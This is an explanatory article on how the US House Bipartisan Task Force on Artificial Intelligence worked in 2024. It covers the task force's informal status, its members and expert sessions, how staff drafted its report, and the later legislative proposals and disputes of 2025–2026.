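# How the US House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence worked in 2024: meetings, experts and drafting

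## What the task force was and what it was asked to do

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 US representatives, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress should do about AI. They met about 25 times, largely in closed sessions with invited experts, and published a long report that December. They had no power to make law or to send bills to the full House.

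Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, created the task force on 20 February 2024, each naming twelve members. They made Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, the chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the co-chair (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). They asked for a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". Committees of jurisdiction are the standing House committees, each with authority over bills on certain subjects. Any AI bill that followed from the report would have to go through them.

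The Senate and the White House had both acted on AI before the House formed its task force. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, convened a series of closed AI Insight Forums, and his working group was already preparing a report on them when the task force began, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024). President Biden had signed a wide-reaching executive order on AI in October 2023. Legislation had stalled, however, as Reuters reported in *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024), and The Hill pointed out that the Senate had yet to pass any new AI regulation despite its forums.

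### Different ideas of the job

The charge left room for disagreement about what the group was for. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and one of the 24, thought of it as triage. He counted 191 AI bills pending in Congress, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and wanted to get down to five or ten that could pass that year. (A tracker at the American Action Forum, a think tank, had only 78, as Nextgov reported in *House forms new task force to tackle AI*. Presumably the two counts differ over what makes a bill an AI bill.)

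At an event on Capitol Hill on 5 March 2024, Obernolte said the task force was there to create a regulatory framework to which Congress could later add separate pieces of legislation. He said that "the purpose of the task force is not education", which the House's AI Caucus, a voluntary group of interested members, had already been providing to colleagues for a year. MeriTalk reported that he thought a single large statute modelled on the European Union's AI Act was very unlikely, and that he preferred "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years". In his view, Congress would begin with the short-term harms and take more time over the ones it did not yet understand. He was working on data privacy outside the task force, because privacy law covers much more than AI.

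Obernolte also said he expected Congress to face a choice very soon. It could follow Europe and build a new bureaucracy for AI, or it could give existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, the tools to handle AI in their own fields, an approach usually called sectoral regulation. He presented the choice as open, though his phrase "brand-new bureaucracy" made the first option sound unattractive.

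The line about education did not fit well with later remarks. When the report came out, Johnson said that Congress now had "a better understanding" of how to handle the technology, and Obernolte hoped that the report would "inform the Congress and the American people" (press release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*). Most people would call that education. It may be hard to give legislators a framework for legislation on such a new subject without also teaching them about it.

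### How a House committee works

Congress usually studies subjects and writes bills through standing committees. Each party nominates its own members to these committees, and the House approves the nominations by resolution. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research arm, describes this procedure in *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. The Speaker refers each new bill to the committee responsible for its subject. If a bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can refer it to several committees, none of which may amend portions that fall entirely outside its own field. AI spans many subjects, so a single bill on its use in hospitals, banks and weapons could go to the Energy and Commerce, Financial Services and Armed Services committees.

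House committees gather evidence mainly in public hearings, under detailed rules collected in the *Committees* chapter of the manual *House Practice* (edition for the 2017–2018 Congress). The chair normally has to announce a hearing at least a week ahead. Press and public may attend unless the committee, with a majority present, votes in open session to exclude them for one of a few permitted reasons, such as national security. Every member gets five minutes with each witness, and the minority party can insist on a day for witnesses it chooses. Witnesses from outside government who submit written statements must, as far as practicable, disclose related federal grants and contracts, and related payments from foreign governments. Lying to the committee is a felony. Any transcript must be close to word for word.

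After the hearings, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members go through the text of a bill, amend it and vote on whether to report it (send it to the full House). Members must have the text 24 hours in advance. The committee publishes the result of every roll-call vote, and a majority of its members must be present when it votes to report the bill. Committees can also issue subpoenas, orders to testify or hand over documents. The House can cite anyone who ignores a subpoena for contempt, a crime that carries a fine and imprisonment.

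### A group without formal powers

Almost none of this applied to the AI task force. Johnson and Jeffries set it up on their own authority as party leaders. Their announcement mentions no House resolution, and there is no sign that the House voted on one. According to House Practice, "task forces" have no formal recognition or authority under the standing rules unless the House itself establishes them, and the power to issue subpoenas does not extend to them. Those passages concern task forces inside a committee, but a group that two party leaders assembled outside any committee could hardly have had more authority.

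The task force therefore could not receive bills, mark them up or report them, and it could not compel anyone to appear. It also had none of a committee's duties. In an interview for Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte spoke of holding "hearings", but the rules did not require him to give a week's notice of them, take a vote before closing them to the public, or let the other party call its own witnesses. Any equal treatment of the two parties depended on the leaders' agreement.

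The House could have set up the AI task force differently. Five months later, on 24 July 2024, it created a task force on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, by a vote of 416 to 0 according to that body's page, *About the Task Force*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1367* (2024) makes the new group a committee "for all purposes of law or rule". Its chair could issue subpoenas and order sworn depositions. It had its own staff and money from the House's accounts, and other committees had seven days to hand over their records. It could have up to 13 members, of whom the Speaker was to appoint no more than six after consulting the minority leader, which left room for a partisan majority.

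The AI task force needed subpoena power less than investigators of a security failure do, because a group that wants advice on AI policy can mostly just ask for it. Such investigators should expect reluctant witnesses and missing documents, so they need a way to compel cooperation. For the task force, the greater loss from staying informal was the public record that comes with a hearing.

The House has long used task forces. *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek 1999), a Congressional Research Service paper, describes them as flexible devices for problems that do not fit neatly within one committee's jurisdiction. In the 1990s, the aides of task force members generally did the staff work. Task forces also tended to weaken the committees and their chairs. In 1991 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, complained that "this task force disease has become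 contagious", and House Democrats adopted a party rule that gave the committees of jurisdiction at least five legislative days with any measure drafted by a leadership task force. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich picked eight members to write a Medicare bill outside the normal committee channels.

Most of the groups in Oleszek's account belonged to one party. The bipartisan ones he names from the late 1990s include some with narrow jobs, such as the Hong Kong transition and the appointment of a House chaplain. An evenly split task force on a subject as broad as AI was more ambitious. Given that history, the phrase "in consultation with committees of jurisdiction" seems meant to reassure committee chairs that nobody intended to bypass them. Neither leader said so publicly, so this is an inference, but it fits the way they chose the members.

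### The members

The task force's 24 members came from 20 committees. Nextgov highlighted Science, Space and Technology; Ways and Means; Judiciary; and Appropriations. If the task force recommended something on patents or medical devices, one of its members probably sat on the committee that could act on it, and could warn colleagues in advance about what that committee would not accept. But the task force had no power over the committees, and a member's agreement to a recommendation did not bind the chair or other members of their committee.

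The leaders also picked people who already knew the subject. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI (The Washington Times, 2024) and worked as a computer engineer and video game developer (Law360, *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*). Lieu calls himself "a recovering Computer Science major". Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, co-chaired the AI Caucus, and Obernolte and Beyer were vice-chairs. Beyer was also a graduate student in machine learning at the time. Nextgov said all 24 members had some level of AI expertise, but the launch coverage documents the backgrounds of only these four.

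Seven of the 24 members represented California and four represented Florida, so the two states supplied nearly half of the task force. California had more than a quarter of the task force's seats, compared with about one in eight seats in the House (52 of 435).

The members had a "wide spectrum of political views", as Lieu later put it, and included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, from the left of the Democratic party, and Republicans such as Darrell Issa and Kat Cammack. But the leaders drew heavily on people who already got on well. Beyer said at the launch that AI had remained "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties" in an otherwise chaotic Congress, as FedScoop reported in *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. Choosing such members helps explain how the 24 could hope to agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of what the other 411 House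 members would accept than the even party split might suggest.

### From launch to release

The task force first met in March 2024, in a closed session in Johnson's office. Johnson opened the meeting, and members then raised deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and intellectual property. They also discussed whether the country should create a broad new licensing scheme or rely on its existing regulators. Obernolte told Fox News that the top task was to issue a report by the end of the year, with a framework based on several "pillars" still to be drawn from members' concerns.

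The task force then held months of sessions with experts, after which staff drafted the report. Later in the year, Obernolte told Punchbowl News that a draft was finished and would go to the members within days (*House AI draft report heading to task force members*). They would have "some time to review" it, and he would collect their comments at a meeting.

Johnson and Jeffries received the finished report on 17 December 2024. In February their offices had promised principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, but in December they mentioned only principles and recommendations. The difference between the press releases is weak evidence that the plan changed, and GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* had told readers at the outset not to expect legislation from the group. The report's date matters more, because that Congress ended seventeen days later, on 3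 January 2025, and pending bills expire at the end of each Congress. The report therefore came too late to help Beyer's five or ten bills. Its readers would be the committees of the next Congress, and Lieu called it "only the first step".

The report has 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Lawfare describes the findings as based on seven principles. Under these principles, Congress should identify whether an AI issue is really new, promote innovation, protect against risks and harms, use AI in government, keep regulation sector-specific, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the center of AI policy.

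## Who the task force heard: the published list of panels and experts

The fullest public record of the task force's sessions is Appendix II of its report, which lists events and guests. The official copy of the report is on the House Science Committee's website. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*, a page by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, directs readers there.

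The list has 16 headings. Some are for panels on a single topic, such as deepfakes, intellectual property or the preemption of state law. Others cover roundtables with leaders of AI companies and meetings with the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had its own session. For a session on national security, the task force named the agencies that attended but no individuals. The appendix has no dates and doesn't distinguish sessions open to the public from closed ones.

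### The company roundtables

The most famous guests came to the roundtables. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere represented developers of large language models. Other guests were Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models; Thomas Siebel, then head of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and government agencies; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies.

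Most of the roundtable guests ran or funded companies that any new AI law would affect. Max Tegmark was an exception. He is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Andreessen has argued publicly that fears about such systems are misplaced, so the task force heard from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The list of names does not show what the guests asked for or how hard the members questioned them.

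### Counting the experts

Appendix II lists about 58 people by name. The count below groups them by affiliation, with each person in only one group. It leaves out the agencies at the national security session because it covers only named individuals.

| Affiliation | Named people (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 19 |
| Think tanks, labor and civil society | 15 |
| Universities | 9 |
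| Government and national laboratories | 8 |
| Trade or professional associations | 7 |

Some guests could go in more than one group. Tegmark works for a university and runs a nonprofit. The Copyright Alliance, which had a representative on the intellectual property panel, speaks for copyright owners much as a trade association would, but it also has individual creators as members. Andreessen invests in AI companies but does not build AI himself, so a stricter count of companies would exclude him. Reclassifying a few such guests would change the totals slightly but not the order of the largest groups.

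About a third of the named guests came from companies and investors. Adding trade and professional associations brings the total to 26, or 45 percent. This larger figure combines groups that want quite different things, which matters if it is used to gauge industry influence. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Motion Picture Association, which both sent representatives to the task force, speak for companies whose songs and films are valuable as training data, so on copyright they are more likely to oppose OpenAI than to support it.

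A head count also gives a panelist who shared an hour and a half with five others the same weight as a chief executive at a roundtable. The appendix does not give the length of either session. It also doesn't list anyone who asked for a hearing and didn't get one, or who turned down an invitation. Without those names, it is hard to tell whether a group had few guests because of chance, its own lack of interest, or the task force's unwillingness to hear from it.

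### Intellectual property and deepfakes

The intellectual property panel is the easiest to reconstruct because one of the participating organizations wrote about it. The Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*, a review of 2024, describes a 90-minute closed-door briefing in July with six panelists. At least three, from the Alliance itself, the Recording Industry Association and the Motion Picture Association, represented copyright owners. Another was Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

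The panel discussed legal protection for a person's voice, image and likeness, and the need for transparency. It also discussed who should be liable when an AI system's output infringes a copyright, and whether anyone can copyright a work made wholly or partly with AI. Fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, came up only "at a very high level", according to the Alliance. AI developers rely on this doctrine to defend training their models on copyrighted works, and it is arguably the most important of these issues for both sides. The six speakers had 90 minutes, an average of 15 minutes each if no member asked a question, so the panel could hardly have covered fair use in depth.

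The report's chapter on intellectual property covers similar topics. Its four issues are the use of protected works in training, rights in AI outputs, transparency, and individuals' rights over their own identity. The task force largely held back from recommending legislation on them because so many lawsuits were pending (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). The overlap doesn't show that the July panel shaped the chapter, because the Alliance called the topics of the briefing "typical", and they would probably have come up in any discussion of AI and copyright that year.

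In February 2024 a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing in Los Angeles on AI and identity, where Rothman testified. A later hearing in the same series dealt with legal protection for inventions and creative works made with AI's help. The web page for the Los Angeles hearing, House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, lists the other witnesses, including the country singer Lainey Wilson and the head of the Recording Academy. It also lists written answers that Rothman gave afterwards to questions from Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and a statement from the Motion Picture Association that Darrell Issa, a member of the task force, had put on the record.

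Rothman's advice to the subcommittee is therefore public. The task force published no equivalent for the July briefing, so people who were not there cannot check whether she gave the same advice or whether any of the other five panelists disputed it.

The deepfakes panel is even less well documented. Appendix II names its guests, but there is no account of the discussion like the Alliance's. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024), a standing committee, held a public hearing on deepfakes on 12 March 2024, and anyone can download the printed record from the government's website. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, belonged to both that committee and the task force, so unlike the public, he was in a position to compare what the two groups of experts said.

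A closed session can leave more of a record than a list of names. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, the report that followed Schumer's AI Insight Forums, has an appendix that lists attendees and links to their written statements. More than 150 experts took part. The statements show what each expert chose to tell the senators, though they don't record the discussion. The House task force could have asked its guests for a page or two each and published the results while keeping its meetings closed.

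### Missing names and missing subjects

In its report, the task force said it had heard from more than 100 experts and presented the appendix as the full list, but the appendix has only about 58 names. The larger figure may include officials who attended for their agencies, as at the national security session, or people who spoke to members or staff outside the listed events, so the gap doesn't show that the total is false. It does mean that the breakdown by affiliation above covers perhaps half of the people who advised the task force. If most of the unnamed experts were government officials, for example, industry's share of the whole would be well below 45 percent.

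At least one set of meetings seems to be missing from the list. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) reports Obernolte saying that the task force met Donald Trump's technology transition team and David Sacks, whom Trump had picked as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Neither appears in Appendix II. The meetings may have come too late, since Trump won the election only six weeks before the report came out and staff may have finished the list by then. The omission matters more than most would because Sacks had long argued for less regulation, as Kudrin and colleagues note, and was about to help run AI policy in the White House. Readers might want to know whether he spoke to the task force before or after it settled its recommendations.

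Agriculture is the clearest case of a subject with a chapter and no listed panel. In March 2024 Obernolte told Fox News that he had in mind "maybe a hearing or two" on each of the framework's pillars. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the agriculture chapter covers data-guided farm machinery, water supply forecasts, wildfire detection and the use of AI in commodities trading. Committee staff are a likely source of this material. Other experts may have discussed farming at a session with a different title, but no farmer, agronomist or farm equipment maker appears to have had a panel at which members could ask questions about it.

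The task force also had no panel devoted to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the danger that very capable systems could cause vast harm through misuse or because people lose control of them. Suitable guests were available, since Tegmark's institute campaigns on the subject and both OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers who work on it. Members may have raised it at the roundtables or in the national security session, but unlike deepfakes, it did not get its own session.

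This fits Obernolte's view that Congress should start with the short-term harms. One could reply that a poorly understood risk is a good reason to call in experts. A study group takes little effort compared with a law, and it can look into a danger without committing anyone to regulate it. But the 24 members had other committees to attend, and they had perhaps two dozen sessions to cover subjects from bank lending to data centers. Some subjects were bound to get little or no time, and the appendix gives no reasons for the choice.

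### How many meetings, and were any of them public?

Two sources give the number 25 but describe what was counted differently. The task force "met 25 times in 2024", according to *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, an account by The Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy group, of an event it hosted with two of the members. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) gives the figure as "25 hearings and roundtables". The task force's own report mentions multiple hearings but gives no number.

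The figure is compatible with the 16 headings in the appendix. A heading for roundtables or for executive branch meetings can cover several dates. The task force also met without outside experts, for instance to collect members' comments on the draft, and such a meeting would have no guests to list. If the 25 includes meetings of that kind, then Bloomberg Government's description is a little loose and the number of sessions with experts was lower. (It presumably doesn't include the dinner that Obernolte gave for members at his Capitol Hill home that spring, which Bloomberg Government also mentions.)

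The word "hearings" is more misleading than the number, since the task force was not a committee. Obernolte did expect to hold something similar to a committee hearing. He told Fox News that some sessions would be closed and others would have "a more traditional format", with witnesses and formal questions and answers. The task force seems never to have held a session of the second kind. Press coverage and members' accounts contain no sign of a public hearing, and no transcript of one has surfaced. The House's committee calendar might list one, but the lack of a notice would not prove that no hearing took place, since the task force had no duty to post its meetings there.

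It seems unlikely, though possible, that a session or two had an audience and attracted no attention. The group's guests included Altman and Andreessen, so reporters would have wanted to be there.

### Advice in writing

Some outside advice reached members in writing. Kudrin and colleagues write that the task force aimed to take in "a significant amount of feedback from the public", both as a group and through individual members. Their only example is a request for information issued by Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor.

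Bera (2024) asked 17 questions in *The State of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* and accepted replies from 20 March to 6 May. The questions covered how widely hospitals used AI, what clinical evidence supported it, how to protect patients from bias and breaches of privacy, and what Congress could do. He also asked how to "guarantee proper reimbursement and coverage" for AI technologies, which seems to assume that insurers should pay for them.

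Bera addressed his letter to experts rather than the general public. It went to think tanks, academics, industry officials and other experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bera Examining How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Health Care* (2024). The American College of Radiology (2024), which replied, called it a "targeted" request. Bera wrote that the answers would guide "myself and Congress" and had them sent to his own office. He mentioned his seat on the task force but did not promise to share the answers with it. The California Hospital Association sent copies of its reply directly to Obernolte and Lieu.

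The American Hospital Association also replied, and its letter shows how hard it is to trace the influence of advice on the report. "Technology is most effectively regulated based on how and where it is used," AHA (2024) told Bera, arguing for rules specific to each sector. The task force recommended that approach in December. Obernolte, its chair, later defended it in similar terms at the Ripon Society's event, giving the example of an AI risk that may be unacceptable in a medical device but harmless in a video game. But he had been speaking up for existing regulators since early March, two months before the AHA wrote. The letter may have strengthened his case with other members, or it may only have repeated what he already believed.

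## How staff and committees drafted the report, and whether its consensus held

Congressional aides drafted the report from what the task force had heard. In the acknowledgments, the task force credits four of them with leading the work: Dean Alderucci, Holten Stringer, Alan McQuinn and Connie Hsueh. It also names 18 other aides and thanks the staff of House committees.

At least 12 of these 22 people seem to have worked for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In February 2025, two months after the report's release, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, invited members and aides to a policy retreat in Florida. The invitation list, in a travel disclosure on the website of the Clerk of the House, shows Alderucci, Stringer, McQuinn and nine of the other 18 aides at the Science Committee, two aides working for Obernolte and two for Lieu. Hsueh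 and the remaining five aides are not on the list. Alderucci was a Congressional Innovation Fellow, a technologist whom the nonprofit TechCongress placed in Congress.

This evidence is imperfect. A new Congress had begun in January 2025, and aides often change jobs at such times. The think tank also chose staff from committees that deal with science and technology, so it was less likely to invite an aide from, say, the Agriculture Committee. The six missing people may well have worked for other committees.

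The Science Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but has no authority over copyright, banking or medical devices. Its staff could probably have drafted the material on research and standards themselves, but for many other subjects they would have needed help from the committees with jurisdiction over them. Hakeem Jeffries's office said in December 2024 that the task force had developed the report in consultation with those committees, but did not explain what the consultation involved.

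Committee chairs, who were all Republicans, could also weigh in through their party. On 13 June 2024, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gathered the chairs and the task force's Republican members to discuss the party's position on AI for the rest of the year and the next Congress, according to Axios' *Catch me up* (2024). His spokesperson called the meeting a "first step". It gave the chairs an early chance to object to ideas, though there is no public account of whether they did.

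### Text from the Financial Services Committee

The clearest sign that a committee helped draft the report is in the chapter on financial services, which cites a "Working Group participant" even though the members belonged to a task force.

It almost certainly refers to a different body, the House Financial Services Committee's bipartisan AI Working Group. Patrick McHenry, the committee's Republican chair, and Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat, set up the 12-member group in January 2024. The group held six roundtables between January and May, and in July the committee published a staff report on them, *AI Innovation Explored*. That report has a nearly identical sentence about the participant.

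Both texts also sketch the history of AI in finance, mention that regulators use AI to detect violations of their rules, and include housing alongside finance when they call for protecting consumers and investors. Housing is part of the committee's jurisdiction, which may explain why it appears in a chapter on financial services. Any two accounts of AI in banking would overlap somewhat, but the stray "Working Group" is harder to explain unless the task force's drafters copied the passage or the committee's staff supplied it. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, and Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, sat on both bodies, so the task force had members who knew about the earlier work.

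Reusing it was sensible because the working group had heard from 11 federal agencies and offices and 29 other participants, many more than the task force could have fitted into its own schedule for one subject. But this evidence is even harder for the public to check than what the task force heard at its own sessions. The committee's staff described the 29 only by type, such as "a credit union" or "a digital debt collector". By those descriptions, 24 were businesses or financial institutions, two were research nonprofits, and three spoke for consumers, investors or fair housing. Industry was much more heavily represented than in the task force's own guest list, perhaps because the roundtables were mostly about how firms use AI.

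The participants' anonymity makes their claims hard to judge. One told the working group that AI models had helped lenders approve more mortgages and other loans, including a 177 percent increase in approvals for Black applicants. The staff report gives no study or data to support this, and readers cannot look for any without the company's name.

The committee's staff also concluded that regulators must apply existing laws to AI and look for gaps in them, which is close to the sectoral regulation the task force later recommended. Their first conclusion was that the committee should take a leading role in overseeing AI in finance and housing. If other committees wanted the same role in their own fields, they would have found sectoral regulation easy to accept, because it keeps each field under its current regulator and therefore its current committee. If a new AI agency had been created, Congress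 would have had to decide which committee oversaw it.

That is a guess based on one committee's example, which doesn't show how staff wrote the other 14 chapters. But the example makes it more plausible that committee staff supplied material on subjects for which the task force held no panel, such as agriculture.

### What changed between the drafts

Members saw the full text only after staff had finished the draft that Punchbowl News reported on. The published version is 273 pages long, so busy members presumably read the chapters closest to their own committee's work carefully and skimmed many of the rest.

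Issa told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions but rather is very inclusive". Issa is a fellow Republican, but a Democrat described how the text changed before publication.

Bill Foster of Illinois told FedScoop (*House AI task force releases final report*) that earlier drafts were "more restrictive in singling out individual pieces of legislation". He said the final recommendations were mostly about "flagging issues that Congress may want to consider getting involved in".

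Foster's first remark is ambiguous. He may have meant that the earlier drafts committed Congress to particular bills and that the task force later loosened the language, or that the earlier drafts named fewer bills than the final version. The first reading fits better with his remark about flagging issues, since he was apparently contrasting the two versions. But FedScoop quotes only part of his sentence, and nobody has published the drafts.

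The report's treatment of the CREATE AI Act supports the first reading. The bill would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers access to computing power and data. The task force's chair, Obernolte, and two of its leading Democrats, Eshoo and Beyer, had all sponsored it in 2023, and Beyer later called it "wildly bipartisan". The report mentions the bill, according to Axios, but the task force took a weak position on it, recommending only that Congress monitor the pilot program "in preparation for a possible full-scale" version.

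Foster's description does not fit every recommendation. The task force wanted to require agencies to tell people in plain language when AI had meaningfully contributed to a decision about them, and to offer them an appeal. That is specific enough to start drafting a bill. It applies to the government's own use of AI, which Congress can direct without regulating private companies, so Republicans who wanted light regulation of industry had less reason to object.

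Members disagreed about how lightly Congress should regulate AI. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, told FedScoop a few weeks before the release that Congress should let industry "do what they do best, and that's innovate". Foster wanted "a very strong human in the loop". The task force recommended human involvement in highly consequential decisions. It also wrote that Congress should not place undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk", a standard that Cammack and Foster could both accept while disagreeing about which risks met it.

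### Beyer's fourteen bills

Beyer recalled a more definite agreement in *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, a Nextgov article about a webinar that aired on 27 May 2025. He said that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific legislative proposals. Some passed committee in 2024, but none reached a vote in the full House, "for strange but real reasons" that he did not explain. Members had since reintroduced all of them, but no committee had yet taken them up.

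The article names only the CREATE AI Act as an example of the group's bipartisan bills, and no public list of all 14 has surfaced. Nextgov says the report endorsed more than a dozen bills, which is hard to reconcile with Foster's description of the report, and with the cautious wording on the CREATE AI Act in particular.

Both members could be right. The task force's 24 members might have agreed on a list of bills, perhaps to press House leaders for votes before the end of the year, and then kept it out of the report. Or an earlier draft might have contained the list, and the task force removed it after committee chairs or party leaders objected. Beyer may also have been counting bills that the report mentions with approval. We have no good way to choose between these explanations without the drafts or a list.

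The difference affects how much the members can be said to have agreed on. Fourteen bills with support from all 24 members would be a substantial achievement, and more than the five or ten that Beyer had hoped to pass when the task force began. But a private endorsement is less useful to Congress than a public one, because other House members could not cite it and voters could not hold the 24 to it.

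### One panel and one cautious chapter

The chapter on preemption of state law shows how the task force handled a subject its members disagreed on. Many states were considering AI laws in 2024. Companies complained about having to follow different rules in each state, while supporters of the state laws pointed out that Congress had passed little to replace them.

The task force heard four experts on the subject, including two with differing views on regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for limiting state regulation of AI, while Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, has called for stronger rules on AI companies.

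The chapter has five findings:

- Congress could use preemption to pursue various objectives.
- Preemption raises complicated legal and policy questions.
- A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.
- A law can preempt in several ways at once, for example by overriding some state rules and leaving others alone.
- Any preemptive law needs definitions that suit its purpose.

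All of this is true, and Thierer and Hartzog could probably both have agreed with it. But a state legislator wondering whether Congress was about to override a bill would have learned nothing from it about the task force's intentions.

The chapter's only recommendation is for a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors. Such a study is worth doing because a law that overrides state rules on "AI systems" could also cancel parts of older laws on insurance, hiring or consumer protection, depending on how Congress defines the term. It would be reckless to pass such a law without knowing which parts. But a study can't settle whether states should be free to set stricter rules than Congress does. That depends partly on how much one trusts Congress to act, and the task force had no shared answer.

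### The vote on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, before a careful study could have been finished, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. Obernolte sat on the committee that wrote the provision and defended it there. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

By then two of the task force's 24 members had left the House. Eshoo had retired, and Michelle Steel, a California Republican, had lost her seat. All 11 remaining Republicans voted for the package, and all 11 remaining Democrats voted against it.

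The vote is weak evidence that the consensus on AI had collapsed, because the package also cut taxes and Medicaid spending, and almost everyone voted with their party. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was not on the task force, voted for it and said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July, with all but one Republican in favour.

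The Republicans did not break any promise by supporting the ban either, since the report takes no position on whether Congress should preempt state laws. The consensus arguably survived because it had never covered the point in dispute, but the report therefore gave Congress little guidance on it.

### Two proposals in 2026

The task force did not continue. Obernolte told Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025) in February 2025 that he was pushing for a select committee on AI, which the House would have to create by a vote. In May Beyer said that members of both parties were encouraging Johnson to set up some kind of successor. By April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte were calling themselves the task force's former heads. Lieu had become a co-chair of a Democratic group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Foushee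 had also served on the task force.

Lieu and Obernolte were still working together on 27 April 2026, when they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals meant to carry out many of the report's recommendations. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), the bill would develop voluntary standards and tests for AI, expand researchers' access to shared resources, update the rules for federal agencies and pay for education and training. It would also raise penalties for fraud and impersonation using AI, give victims of deepfakes better legal remedies and support whistleblowers.

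The package is the best evidence that the 2024 agreement had substance. Sixteen months after the report, the task force's Republican and Democratic leaders put their names to legislation based on it. Most of the proposals already had sponsors from both parties, though, so Lieu and Obernolte were mainly collecting agreements that other members had reached. The summary from Lieu's office also doesn't mention overriding state laws or setting binding safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. The package will lapse unless it becomes law before 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends.

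Obernolte took on those harder subjects with a different Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan says that it "establishes real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had sat on the financial services working group, describes it as a national standard for how companies develop AI models and complains of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her description implies that the draft would override some state laws but still let states protect children.

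Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer rejected the discussion draft the same day. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they write that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and cannot be the basis for productive dialogue. The second criticism is unusually harsh, since the sponsors had released the draft to start a dialogue. The three do not name the provisions they object to, so it is unclear whether they objected mainly to preemption or thought the rules for developers too weak.

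Democrats were divided over the draft. Three supported its release: Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Of the six members who backed the draft, only two had served on the task force, both Republicans: Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida. Franklin said that it "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force", but the task force's Democratic co-chair had just come out against the draft.

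## Closed sessions or public hearings: the reasons for each and the effect on the agreement

In March 2024, a week after the first meeting, Obernolte told Fox News that the sessions were closed because he wanted members to feel comfortable asking questions that might "expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". He also thought lawmakers and witnesses would speak more freely in private. A more public phase was supposed to follow but apparently never did.

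The worry about looking ignorant is reasonable. Few members of Congress know how a language model works, and a video of a representative asking a basic question can embarrass them for years. If members keep quiet to avoid that, they will understand less of what they later vote on. However, this concern fits badly with Obernolte's statement, in the same month, that the task force was not there for education. It is also a stronger reason to keep members' questions private than to withhold what the head of an AI company told them in reply.

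Members of both parties praised the atmosphere. Ocasio-Cortez told Bloomberg Government it was "a pretty collaborative environment" where people could share thoughtful views. Obernolte did not follow the committee tradition of running meetings by seniority and party. Issa said Obernolte encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves, and Beyer said Obernolte wanted a comfortable atmosphere free of politics. Obernolte also gave dinners for colleagues, a habit from his years in the California assembly.

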